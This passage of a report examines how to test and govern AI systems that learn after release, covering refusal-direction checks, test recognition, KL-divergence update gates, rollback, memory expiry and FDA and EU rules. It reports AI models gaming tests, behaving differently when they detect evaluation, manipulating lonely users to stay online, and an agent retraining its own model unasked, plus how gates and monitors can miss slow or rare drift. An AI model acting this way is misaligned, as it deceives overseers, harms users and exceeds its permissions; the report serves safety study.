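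While a system has few notes, chance can push it from one pattern into the other. Users can also strengthen a pattern, for example by praising the faster CodeBot that skips its checks. To show that a system is sensitive to small differences, a tester only needs to find two nearly identical histories that diverge, and a single history that settles into a new pattern shows that another stable one exists. Ruling out either problem would require knowing every possible history. An attacker can deliberately search for histories that cause these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to favour learning methods in which small differences shrink over time, and to start testing today's systems to find out how common the problems are.

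### Checking the mechanism behind refusal

All of these methods test a system's behaviour. Barez proposes also looking inside the system, which he compares to checking that a car's brakes are still connected after its engine has modified itself. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update. He suggests that checking perhaps 50 features could be quicker than testing thousands of requests, and could reveal damage before the system answers a request it should refuse. He acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet, because most research into how models work internally, known as interpretability, describes a model at one moment.

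Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open models and found a single direction in each model's internal activity that largely controlled refusal. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activity on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. A developer could therefore check each update by comparing the direction before and after, using a similarity score that equals 1 if the direction has not turned.

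Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether this score tracks safety. They trained models on their three tasks, either alone or with one of two safeguards. The first was a set of example answers showing when to refuse and when to help. The second was dark experience replay, the penalty for departing from the original model's scores that had worked best for Alssum and colleagues. The table shows averages over three of the task orders.

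| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: similarity | Llama: harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and example answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and original scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both safeguards | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

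In Mistral, the direction turned about as far when the model became more dangerous as when it almost stopped complying. With both safeguards, the direction hardly turned, yet compliance fell from 52.1 to 7.1 percent. The drop was welcome, but it shows that behaviour can change greatly while the direction stays nearly the same.

Refusal can also stop depending on the direction. After Llama was trained with the original scores, removing the direction eliminated 71 percent of its refusals, but after training with example answers, removing it eliminated only 6 percent. The model still refused, but mostly through mechanisms that a check of the direction wouldn't cover. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also shift the layer and the position in the text where researchers find the direction, so a check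 at a fixed place may miss it.

Looking for a larger mechanism brings a different problem, because the result can vary from one search to the next. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits, small groups of a model's components that can produce refusals without the rest. The circuits they found contained less than 1 percent of the components, but circuits from separate searches of the same model overlapped by only 26 percent on average. An engineer who ran a fresh search after each update could therefore conclude that most of the mechanism had changed when nothing had. Starting each search from the previous circuit gave steadier results, but the overlap between successive versions still fell from 98 to 78 percent over 20 stages of safety training.

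Interpretability can already help when researchers have two versions of a model to compare. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers listed the internal features of GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One corresponded to a "toxic persona", similar to a pattern found in other research on emergent misalignment. Suppressing this feature made the fine-tuned model behave better, and a developer could check for it after every update. Preserving a known mechanism can also help. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that limiting how far the refusal direction moved during fine-tuning reduced safety risks in several models.

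Comparisons of this kind work best for large, distinctive changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found that earlier methods were not sensitive enough to detect subtle shifts from narrow fine-tuning, the kind a five-hour update might cause. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that it is hard to attribute a feature to fine-tuning, and that researchers still question how faithfully these methods describe what a model computes. For now, an internal check can give a reason to investigate an update, but a good result is weak evidence that the update was safe.

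### Filters, costs and learning from the test

A filter could block harmful answers however the system came to produce them, and Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters will still be useful for clearly harmful content. But filters probably can't replace this testing. Developers tune them on the version they release, so a filter may miss a fault that appears later or raise false alarms about a task the system has since learned to do properly. Filters are also poorly suited to harm that no single message reveals. For example, almost any filter would allow the disappointed goodbye that keeps Tom talking for another half hour.

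In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan suggests checks that could run all the time, such as small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These perform about as well as filters built from a full language model and use a fraction of the compute. Chan cautions that nobody had yet tried them on a continually learning system, and that they would probably not be enough alone. If learning changes the internal activity, the classifier may need retraining.

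A better objection is that testing every personal copy of a model would cost too much. When everyone shares one model, a developer can test every update, as Cursor does every five hours. But asking a million personal copies 1,000 questions each would require a billion answers a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is impractical, which is one reason they want forecasts.

Testing a random sample of copies covers part of the gap. If 1 percent of copies have gone wrong, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. That would alert the developer to a widespread fault, but it wouldn't identify the other 10,000 or so faulty copies. A lightweight monitor could narrow the search. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that uses the items an assistant has retrieved from memory to predict, before the assistant answers, whether memory will cause a failure.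 It caught 97 percent of failures in the medical practice and 98 percent in a simulated university office. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so it would be better for selecting cases for a full test than for blocking answers.

Personal copies also make it harder to say what the right answer is. Chan points to tests that need no answer key because they only check that an irrelevant change doesn't affect the system's behavior. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. Similarly, a tester could ask Ana's CodeBot for the same malware in Python and in Java and see whether it refuses both requests.

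Frequent testing also creates a risk that the system will learn from the tests. Barez and Chan both warn that a system could learn to pass its tests without becoming safer. The direct remedy is to test a copy that cannot learn, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. But if a developer keeps only the updates that pass a certain test, selection will still favour updates suited to that test, even if the system never learns from it. A developer can detect this by keeping some tests out of release decisions and checking whether results on those tests get worse while results on the others stay good.

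### Systems that recognise a test

Testing a copy that cannot learn doesn't help if the system can tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

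| Developer | Lowest-scoring model | Newest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

These scores measure an ability that a model may not use. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model did this rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each safety test is alongside its results.

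Learning from use could widen the gap between how a system behaves in tests and in real use. Suppose users reward CodeBot for giving in when they object to a refusal, and testers pause learning during every test. Everything that teaches CodeBot to give in then comes from conversations that look real. If CodeBot can tell these conversations from tests, it may refuse less often in real use while still refusing in tests, so repeating the tests would not reveal the change. Barez describes a similar possibility, in which a system becomes more cautious when asked formal or systematic questions.

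Testers can make their questions more realistic by taking a real conversation and having the system write the next reply. This works less well for simulated histories, which have to stay convincing for months. If each session has a 2 percent chance of giving the simulation away, independently of the others, the chance that CodeBot notices at least once in 100 sessions is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

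A frozen model that discovered it was being tested would forget this when the session ended, but a system with memory could save the discovery and treat every later session as a test. The tester could delete that note, but then the system would no longer have a history it had produced by itself.

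## Controls on what a released system may learn

A developer can build a deliberate replacement for each of the six limits that came with slow retraining.

| Old limit | Replacement | What triggers it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few update cycles | Minimum interval and staged release | Every planned update | Improvements arrive later |
| Pooled feedback | Limits on personal learning and on rewards for engagement | The design of the reward, or an attempt to save something about a user | A less personal product |
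| Forgetting after each session | Expiry and deletion of memory | A timer or a user's request | Users repeat themselves |
| A fixed object to test | Update gate, reference version and rollback | Every change, or a failed check | More testing, and some lost improvements |
| Developers chose the training data | Filters and learning logs | Every conversation that might become training data | Storage and privacy |
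| Safety training came last | Safety training after updates | Every update, or a fall in refusals | Computation and needless refusals |

Developers got all the old limits together at no extra cost. They have to pay for each replacement separately, and can drop any of them when money or time runs short.

### A minimum interval and staged release

The simplest replacement is to require a fixed interval between versions, such as two weeks. The right length depends on how long faults take to show. If testers need two weeks to notice that CodeBot's security advice has got worse, a one-week interval lets the next version learn from the faulty one before anyone knows.

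Requiring an interval between updates limits how often a model changes but not how much, because the developer can train on two weeks of feedback at once. The rule also doesn't suit memory, since a note about Ana's date format is of little use if CodeBot can't access it for two weeks.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, recommends releasing updates in stages, with criteria for accepting or withdrawing them. In a shadow release, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first.

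Releasing an update to a small group first can fail to reveal rare harm. Suppose a product has a million users, 1 percent of them get the update early, and it harms one user in 1,000. The update would harm about ten people in the early group. If each of them has a one in ten chance of complaining, the developer can expect one complaint on average, with a 37 percent chance of receiving none.

A shadow release can't show how people react. It would reveal that a chatbot sounds disappointed when a user says good night, but not that the user then stays for another half hour. A canary release does show reactions, but it helps only if the developer measures the right ones. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, for example, did well in its trial with real users.

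The survey acknowledges that stronger checks can delay useful improvements, and suggests stricter release rules for systems with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read. Delays also make live reinforcement learning less effective, because it works best on reactions to the current version. Developers would need an exception for urgent repairs, but they could undermine the rules by calling ordinary improvements urgent.

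### Limits on personal learning and on engagement

A system can learn what Ana wants without learning how to influence her. CodeBot needs to learn that her team writes dates with the year first, but not that she stops checking its code when it sounds confident. A developer can list the kinds of personal information that the system may save, and can decline to train separate weights on one person's reactions.

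Copilot, the coding assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, has limits of the first kind. According to GitHub, Copilot saves a user's preferences about coding style and working habits only from interactions that the user started, and uses them only in that user's later interactions. Facts about a repository (a project's store of code) stay with that repository. GitHub gives privacy and security as its reasons, but the repository rule also stops a habit learned in one project from spreading to all the others.

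Such categories are hard to enforce. For example, "Ana prefers short answers without caveats" describes a working habit but could also lead CodeBot to leave out a warning.

For rewards, a developer can leave out time spent and return visits altogether, or cap them. Suppose a chatbot's reward is

*R* = *q* + 0.01 × min(*t*, 20)

where *q* is a score for the quality of the help and *t* is the length of the conversation in minutes. Without the cap, a disappointed goodbye that stretches Tom's conversation from 40 minutes to 70 would add 0.3 to the reward. With the cap it adds nothing, although stretching a five-minute conversation to 20 still pays.

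Keeping engagement out of the reward discards plentiful data, some of which reflects real usefulness. The limit can also fail outside training. If managers choose between versions by checking which one brings people back, they still select for engagement. A rise in the time users spend on the system, without any improvement in what they get done, would be a useful trigger for review.

### Expiry and deletion of memory

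In January, GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's memory to all paying customers and announced that memories would expire after 28 days. By March, the feature was on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Users can switch it off, repository owners can read and delete stored memories, and administrators can control the feature for their whole organisation.

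Expiry keeps a store small. If CodeBot saves five notes on each of 250 working days, it has 1,250 after a year. If each note expires after 28 days, the number levels off at about 100. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that failures caused by memory usually rose as memory filled up, so the difference could matter a lot.

Copilot's timer, however, removes only notes that go unused. GitHub says the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses a note, so a note in daily use could last indefinitely. This is a sensible way to clear out stale information, but the notes in daily use matter most for safety because they affect the most answers. A developer could instead make every note expire after a fixed period unless the user agrees to renew it, though many users would probably agree without reading the note.

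Copilot also checks stored facts about a repository against the current code before using them. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a test in which GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent parts of it. In every case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories.

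This works because the code is an independent record. An attacker who could also change the code might make a false memory pass the check. A preference such as "Ana dislikes warnings" has no line of code to check against, so Copilot itself judges whether it still applies.

Deletion can fail in a more ordinary way. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored online only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to open the settings on GitHub. The commands that delete memory files on the user's own computer don't affect the online copy. And if a developer has already trained a model on the conversation a memory came from, deleting the memory doesn't change the model's weights.

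### How an update gate uses KL divergence

An update gate is a set of checks that a change must pass before it reaches users, such as the tests that Cursor runs before each release. The simplest gates count correct answers and refusals. A broader one measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

*D*(*P* ∥ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

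Here *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities of outcome *y* under the new and old versions, and Σ sums over all outcomes. The result, in bits, is zero when the two versions behave identically and large when the new version often does something that the old one almost never did.

Suppose CodeBot can either refuse a malware request or comply. The old version refuses 95 percent of the time and the new one 90 percent. Then

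*D* = 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.95) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.05) ≈ −0.070 + 0.100 = 0.030 bits

A language model chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens rather than between two outcomes. The gate therefore has the new version write some text, compares the probabilities the two versions give each token, and averages the comparison over the tokens.

Hoy and Celik tested gates of this kind in *STABLE* (October 2025). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on eight items from a set of factual questions, one after another, and repeated this 12 times with different items. Each update was a small correction to the weights, like the matrix *AB* that can store a personal version of a model in little space.

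The gate measured the harm an update did, *f*, and accepted the whole update if *f* was no greater than a limit, ε. Otherwise, it searched for the largest fraction of the update, down to a tenth, that would stay within the limit. If even a tenth did too much harm, it rejected the update.

Hoy and Celik tried three definitions of *f*: the loss of accuracy on earlier items, the loss of confidence in the model's own answers, and the KL divergence. The table compares the final models with one that had learned nothing.

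| What the gate measured | Limit | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Total drift from the original (bits per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost accuracy | 10% | +4.1 | 1.46 |
| Lost accuracy | 7% | +5.0 | 1.39 |
| Lost confidence | 0.08 bits | +2.7 | 1.35 |
| Lost confidence | 0.06 bits | +1.8 | 1.84 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | +1.9 | 1.56 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | −2.5 | 1.46 |

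With the stricter KL limit, the model ended up less accurate than if it had never learned, and it drifted almost as far as with the looser limit. The accuracy figures are noisy, so the ranking of the gates is uncertain. The experiment also didn't compare the gates with learning without a gate, so the results don't show how much any gate helped. It tested factual recall, so it gives no direct evidence about refusals or manipulation.

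Hoy and Celik left a few extreme KL values out of their averages. These typically came from single tokens that the earlier version would almost never have produced. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring typical drift, but a safety team should look at these tokens first because they may mark the start of a new behaviour.

### Slow drift and rare harm

With the 0.7-bit limit, the average update in *STABLE* moved the model 0.25 to 0.45 bits per token from the previous version. The final model was 1.56 bits from the original, more than twice the limit. Small permitted updates can add up, although some of that distance may have come from the first update, which the gate did not check.

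The problem is worse when the steps are tiny and all go in the same direction. In the earlier example of biased feedback, each update lowered CodeBot's refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points. The KL divergence between consecutive versions is then about 0.00000015 bits, which no practical gate would detect. After a year of updates every five hours, CodeBot refuses 77.5 percent of malware requests instead of 95 percent, and its divergence from the tested version is 0.26 bits.

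A developer has to keep the tested version and compare every candidate with it directly, because a running total of the small distances understates how far the system has moved. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving a step cuts its distance to a quarter. The year's 1,750 distances add up to only about 0.0001 bits.

*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a method for repeated safety training in which each candidate must be safer than the current model and stay close to the initial model in following instructions and helping with harmless requests. A product that learns from its users could reverse the roles of safety and usefulness, requiring each update to be more useful than the current version and about as safe as the initial version.

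Good changes also add up, so with a fixed reference, every useful update will eventually push the system past the limit. The developer can then test the current version thoroughly, including with simulated histories, and make it the new reference. But a developer who replaces the reference every month without these tests is again just comparing successive versions, at monthly intervals.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Compare two possible updates:

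| Change in CodeBot's refusals of malware requests | Average KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| From 95 to 90 percent for everyone | 0.030 bits |
| From 95 to 5 percent for one user in 1,000, with no change for the rest | 0.004 bits |

A gate that limits average divergence to 0.01 bits would block the first update and pass the second. In a product with a million users, the second update would almost eliminate refusals for 1,000 of them. The divergence for each of those users is about 3.8 bits, but the other 999,000 bring the average below the limit.

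Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. If the choice between refusing and complying depends on the first word of a 500-token answer, 3.8 bits at that word average to less than 0.008 bits per token.

A developer can set a separate limit for each group of users and examine the largest divergences as well as the average. This requires more test questions, and it protects only the groups somebody has thought of. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to exploit people whose favourite colour was red, a group that a developer would be unlikely to think of.

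### How strict to make the gate

Gates also reject good updates. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems that improve themselves, describes an experiment by Ma and Wu with a simulated pushing task. Given the same stream of possible updates, a gate with a very cautious statistical test accepted none, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6 percent. In separate runs, the system learned better when it accepted every update than when it used either gate. The survey cautions that nobody had yet compared the gates' safety on real hardware, and recommends reporting both how many errors a gate prevents and how many chances to learn it preserves.

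Caution costs so much partly because a test on a limited number of questions is imprecise. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a formula for the margin needed. To be confident that a model's true failure rate is within a limit, testers must measure a rate below that limit by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of test questions and β is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 1,000 questions and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 5 percent, the measured rate would have to be about 1.1 percent or less. With 10,000 questions, 3.8 percent would be low enough.

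Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' main proposal is to calculate a range for every weight before any learning takes place. The model meets a chosen standard as long as all its weights stay within their ranges, so each update doesn't need a separate test. If a weight's range is 0.8 to 1.3 and training would move it to 1.5, the software sets it to 1.3. The guarantee therefore holds for any training data, even data supplied by an attacker. Bakman and colleagues proved limits on tests of a model's answers, but those limits don't rule out this method because it examines the weights themselves.

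The room for learning shrinks as standards accumulate. If a second standard requires the same weight to lie between 1.0 and 1.6, only the range from 1.0 to 1.3 satisfies both. In large, deep networks, the calculated ranges also become narrower than necessary, so the early layers may hardly be able to change. The experiments used small image classifiers and systems that sorted text into categories such as hate speech. A chatbot is much larger, and it would be hard to write a standard that covers everything it should avoid.

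### Rollback

Rollback means restoring an earlier version when something goes wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a "circuit-breaker" that would pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that a system is becoming hard to predict. Simpler triggers include a failed test and a sudden rise in complaints.

Engineers can store a shared model's past versions without much difficulty. Saving a model with 27 billion weights every five hours for a year would take about 95 terabytes. Finding the right version to restore is harder when a fault has developed gradually. If the fault persists once it appears, engineers can test the middle version, discard the half of the history that can't contain its first appearance, and repeat. They would need at most eleven rounds to search a year's 1,752 versions.

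Restoring a model's weights alone may not restore its earlier behaviour. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that an old robot skill may not work with newer memory or software, so developers should store compatible versions of all three together. Similarly, if a faulty version of CodeBot spent a month writing notes, the restored model will still read them.

The survey adds that rollback cannot repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. Rollback also cannot undo the evenings Tom spent with a chatbot instead of with his sister. Because it discards useful learning too, a company may hesitate or restore too recent a version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

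### Filters and learning logs

A filter controls which conversations a system may learn from. Its main weakness is that the system can still learn behavior that gets past it, as sometimes happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations.

Developers can filter some data before the system learns from it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a system that learns from an output only after a monitor has approved it, and predicts that this wouldn't reduce the system's abilities much. A developer could also exclude classes of conversation from training, such as those in which a user seems distressed. The model would then get no reward for what it did to Tom on his worst evenings, but it would also learn nothing from those conversations about how to help.

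In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes requiring detailed logs of what a model learned after release, so that investigators can work out how its behaviour changed. A useful log would link each version of the model to the conversations it learned from, the accounts they came from, the rewards they received and the version's test results.

Knowing who supplied the feedback can reveal an attack. Suppose an update draws on 100,000 conversations, and 2,000 of them reward CodeBot for giving in to people who say they are security professionals. That could be ordinary demand, but if 1,500 of the 2,000 come from 30 accounts opened in the same week, it is probably an attack. A developer could respond by removing those conversations and capping how much any one account can contribute to an update.

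Logs are sensitive because they connect people to what they typed. Keeping them can also conflict with a user's deletion request, although a developer could delete the conversation and keep a record of which version had learned from it. Even a complete log shows only what went into training. Thousands of harmless conversations can together make a model more likely to comply, and nobody reading them one by one would find the cause.

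### Safety training after every update

A developer can regain the last move by training the model on safety examples after each round of learning from users. Suppose users' feedback lowers CodeBot's refusal rate by 0.01 of a point per update, and a round of safety training then closes a tenth of the gap between the current rate and the original 95 percent. The gap, *g*, settles where

*g* = 0.9 × (*g* + 0.01)

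so *g* is 0.09 of a point. CodeBot's refusal rate stays at about 94.9 percent instead of falling to 77.5 percent within a year.

The correction works only for behaviour that the safety examples cover. If none of them involves a lonely user saying good night, nothing counteracts the model's growing habit of sounding disappointed. Williams and colleagues found that the training can also raise test scores without making the model much safer.

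Safety training can also damage a model, so it should have to pass the same checks as other updates. *Safin-1.5* tries several training recipes in each round. If one makes the model worse at following instructions, the method mixes in more general tasks or trains more gently. It then adopts the passing version with the largest gain in safety, or keeps the current model and stops if none passes. Keeping the current model by default is a sensible rule for products too, though a company under pressure to improve every day may find it hard to follow.

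Barez suggests that developers instead separate the stable parts of a system, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. One way to try this would be to keep the original weights fixed and train only a small added correction. Developers could then remove everything the system had learned by removing the correction. But the model's answers would depend on both parts, so the correction could override a refusal without changing the original weights.

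### Readable and bounded updates

These controls are much easier to apply to some kinds of learning than to others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes updates that people can read from opaque ones. It also distinguishes bounded updates from those that let a system drift any distance from the version that was tested, though both distinctions are matters of degree.

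| | Bounded | Unbounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | A short file of notes with a size limit | A library of notes and instructions that grows without limit |
| Opaque | Weights that must stay close to a reference version | Weights that change without limit |

*Enmo Safety* (2026) gives an example of readable updates. Over seven rounds, a second model proposed changes to the written instructions and filter rules around Claude Haiku 4.5. Simple checks threw out five proposals before scoring, four of them because they contained wording that would weaken safety. Of the other eight, the gate accepted two and rejected five. One was interrupted, and the gate rejected it when the second model proposed it again. A ledger recorded every candidate, as well as a change the researchers made to the gate's rules.

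One of the two accepted instructions told the model not to refuse requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of harms. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3 to 26.7 percent, while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1 percent. The other instruction told the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Unsafe behaviour then fell to zero.

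Anyone who reads the second instruction can see that it might make an agent careless about real damage if a company used it with real tools and accounts. The scores did not reveal this risk, and an equivalent change to the weights would have been almost impossible to spot. The scores were also weak evidence for accepting or rejecting instructions. The gate rejected two that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2 and 3.3 percent, but if the test had about 90 questions, those increases amount to one or two answers.

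Storing learning as text has its own risks. The essay points out that an agent whose learning is entirely in files could copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Text may also be too limited for some work. Steven Byrnes, a researcher quoted in the essay, argues that a system that invents whole new fields, each building on the last, would have to keep changing its weights. According to the essay, readable and bounded learning will probably be enough for most jobs, but problems such as cancer research might need more.

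### Keeping unbounded learning inside the company

According to the essay, this difference in ability makes it plausible that AI companies will use agents with unbounded updates mostly internally, and give outside access only to trusted partners with difficult research problems. The public would get frequent snapshots of the internal agent, released as fast as the company could test them thoroughly.

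This would restore much of the old protection for the public, because each snapshot would stay fixed and the internal agent would have no lonely users to learn from. A company's staff could also watch a few internal agents more closely than a million personal copies.

The prediction depends on the essay's stated assumptions that open-source developers don't force companies to compete with similar products and that regulators don't press companies to keep their internal and public systems close together. Companies might also conclude that internal agents are the more dangerous ones, since they may have access to source code, training tools and the weights of other models. In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent used such access, without being asked, to retrain the model it ran on.

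Snapshots would also inherit whatever the internal agent had learned. If its refusals had weakened or it had picked up a bad shortcut, the fault would reach every customer at once unless the company caught it in testing. Keeping unbounded learning inside a company therefore protects the public from manipulation better than it protects anyone from drift. The company would need gates, logs and rollback for its internal system too, and outsiders would find it harder to check that these existed.

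### What developers had documented by late 2026

Few of these controls had reached products by late 2026.

| Stage | Controls |
| --- | --- |
| Documented in products | Expiry, limited scope and review of memories (GitHub); tests before each update (Cursor); restoring an earlier version and removing a faulty reward (OpenAI) |
| Tested in research | KL gates (Hoy and Celik); comparison with an initial model (*Safin-1.5*); readable updates with a ledger (*Enmo Safety*); proven safe ranges for weights (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) |
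| Proposed | Required limits on drift that trigger new tests; required learning logs; circuit-breakers that pause learning |

Anthropic has announced a deliberate delay of at least six weeks, but it applies to pretraining a new flagship model, not to updates from use. Companies may also have undisclosed controls. All the documented measures were voluntary, and most served ordinary commercial purposes as well. GitHub, for example, wants to remove stale facts because they make Copilot perform worse.

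Many of these controls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which is becoming harder. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The finding covers agents in general, not only those that learn from use. It weakens the case for relying on rollback or a circuit-breaker, because both take effect only after a monitor detects a fault. A fixed expiry date or a minimum interval applies whether or not anyone has detected one.

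## Rules for products that change after approval

A law can require a control that a company could otherwise drop at any time. Many product laws require an assessment before sale, and another if the product changes so much that it is effectively a new one. For a system that learns from use, lawmakers have to decide how much change should trigger a new assessment. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million conversations or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

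A rule requiring a new assessment after every CodeBot update would be useless, and so would a rule requiring none. The developer would need 1,752 full assessments a year under the first rule, while under the second a single assessment would have to cover a system that soon behaves differently.

### Medical devices with an approved plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has worked out the most detailed answer. In a 2019 discussion paper, it distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive algorithms, which change with use. The AI devices it had authorised by then were typically locked. A manufacturer might have had to file a new application to retrain one, and could have had to file repeatedly for an adaptive device.

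The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three things:

1. a description of the planned changes
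2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their effects.

For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours in chest scans might allow retraining every three months on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 92 percent of the tumours in a set of scans kept out of training, and the old version would stay in use if the new one failed. The manufacturer would also have to consider what the changes might do together. Using the program on liver scans would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

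The fixed 92 percent minimum keeps small losses from adding up. If the approved version found 94 percent of tumours and the plan instead let each version be one percentage point worse than the last, eight updates over two years could bring the program down to 86 percent without breaking the rule. American law guards against a similar problem when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must use the version that the FDA originally authorised for the comparison.

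Manufacturers have used such plans since at least February 2020, when the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. A plan can cover a device that updates itself, or a locked algorithm that the manufacturer occasionally retrains and releases by hand.

### Could a chatbot have a change plan?

A tumour detector has one job, doctors can usually establish the right answer, and the manufacturer can say in advance what kind of change it wants. Cursor's Tab model is fairly similar, because it does little except suggest edits. But nobody writing a plan for ChatGPT would have listed a growing tendency to mention goblins.

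The developer of a general-purpose model could instead list what must stay the same. CodeBot's plan might require it to refuse at least 94 percent of malware requests, stay within a set distance of its reference version and never be rewarded for time spent. Barez's proposed drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation when a system moves too far, work this way. A regulator would approve the limits on learning without having to approve each thing learned. However, such a plan protects only behaviour that somebody thought to measure.

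A second difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no narrow purpose to exceed. The move from lungs to livers is easy to recognise, but if CodeBot becomes good at finding security holes, its developer can say that helping with code was always its purpose.

Manufacturers also have a strong reason to write these plans. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a plan saves them from making a new submission each time they significantly modify a device. Most chatbots need no approval, so their developers would gain nothing by promising to limit future changes. The FDA's method could work for chatbots only if lawmakers required some kind of approval or customers insisted on a plan before buying.

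### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

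The Act also requires providers to design these systems to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system might favour graduates of one university, then learn from the choices of an employer who followed its advice that these graduates make good candidates. The duty applies whether or not any single update was substantial, so it suits gradual change better than the rule on modifications does.

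Neither rule applies yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that serve as safety components in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider could argue that a system is still exempt even if learning has made it behave very differently, because learning was part of the original design.

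CodeBot and Tom's chatbot are probably not high-risk systems under the Act. But since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a company could break it without meaning to manipulate anyone. It also applies to every version of a system, so nobody has to decide when a new version begins.

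It would still be hard to enforce against the disappointed goodbye. A regulator would have to show that keeping Tom online for another half hour caused significant harm, and might need evidence about a version that existed for only five hours.

### The one-third rule for modified models

General-purpose models come under separate provisions, and the EU's AI Office gained full powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, ComplexDiscovery reports. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

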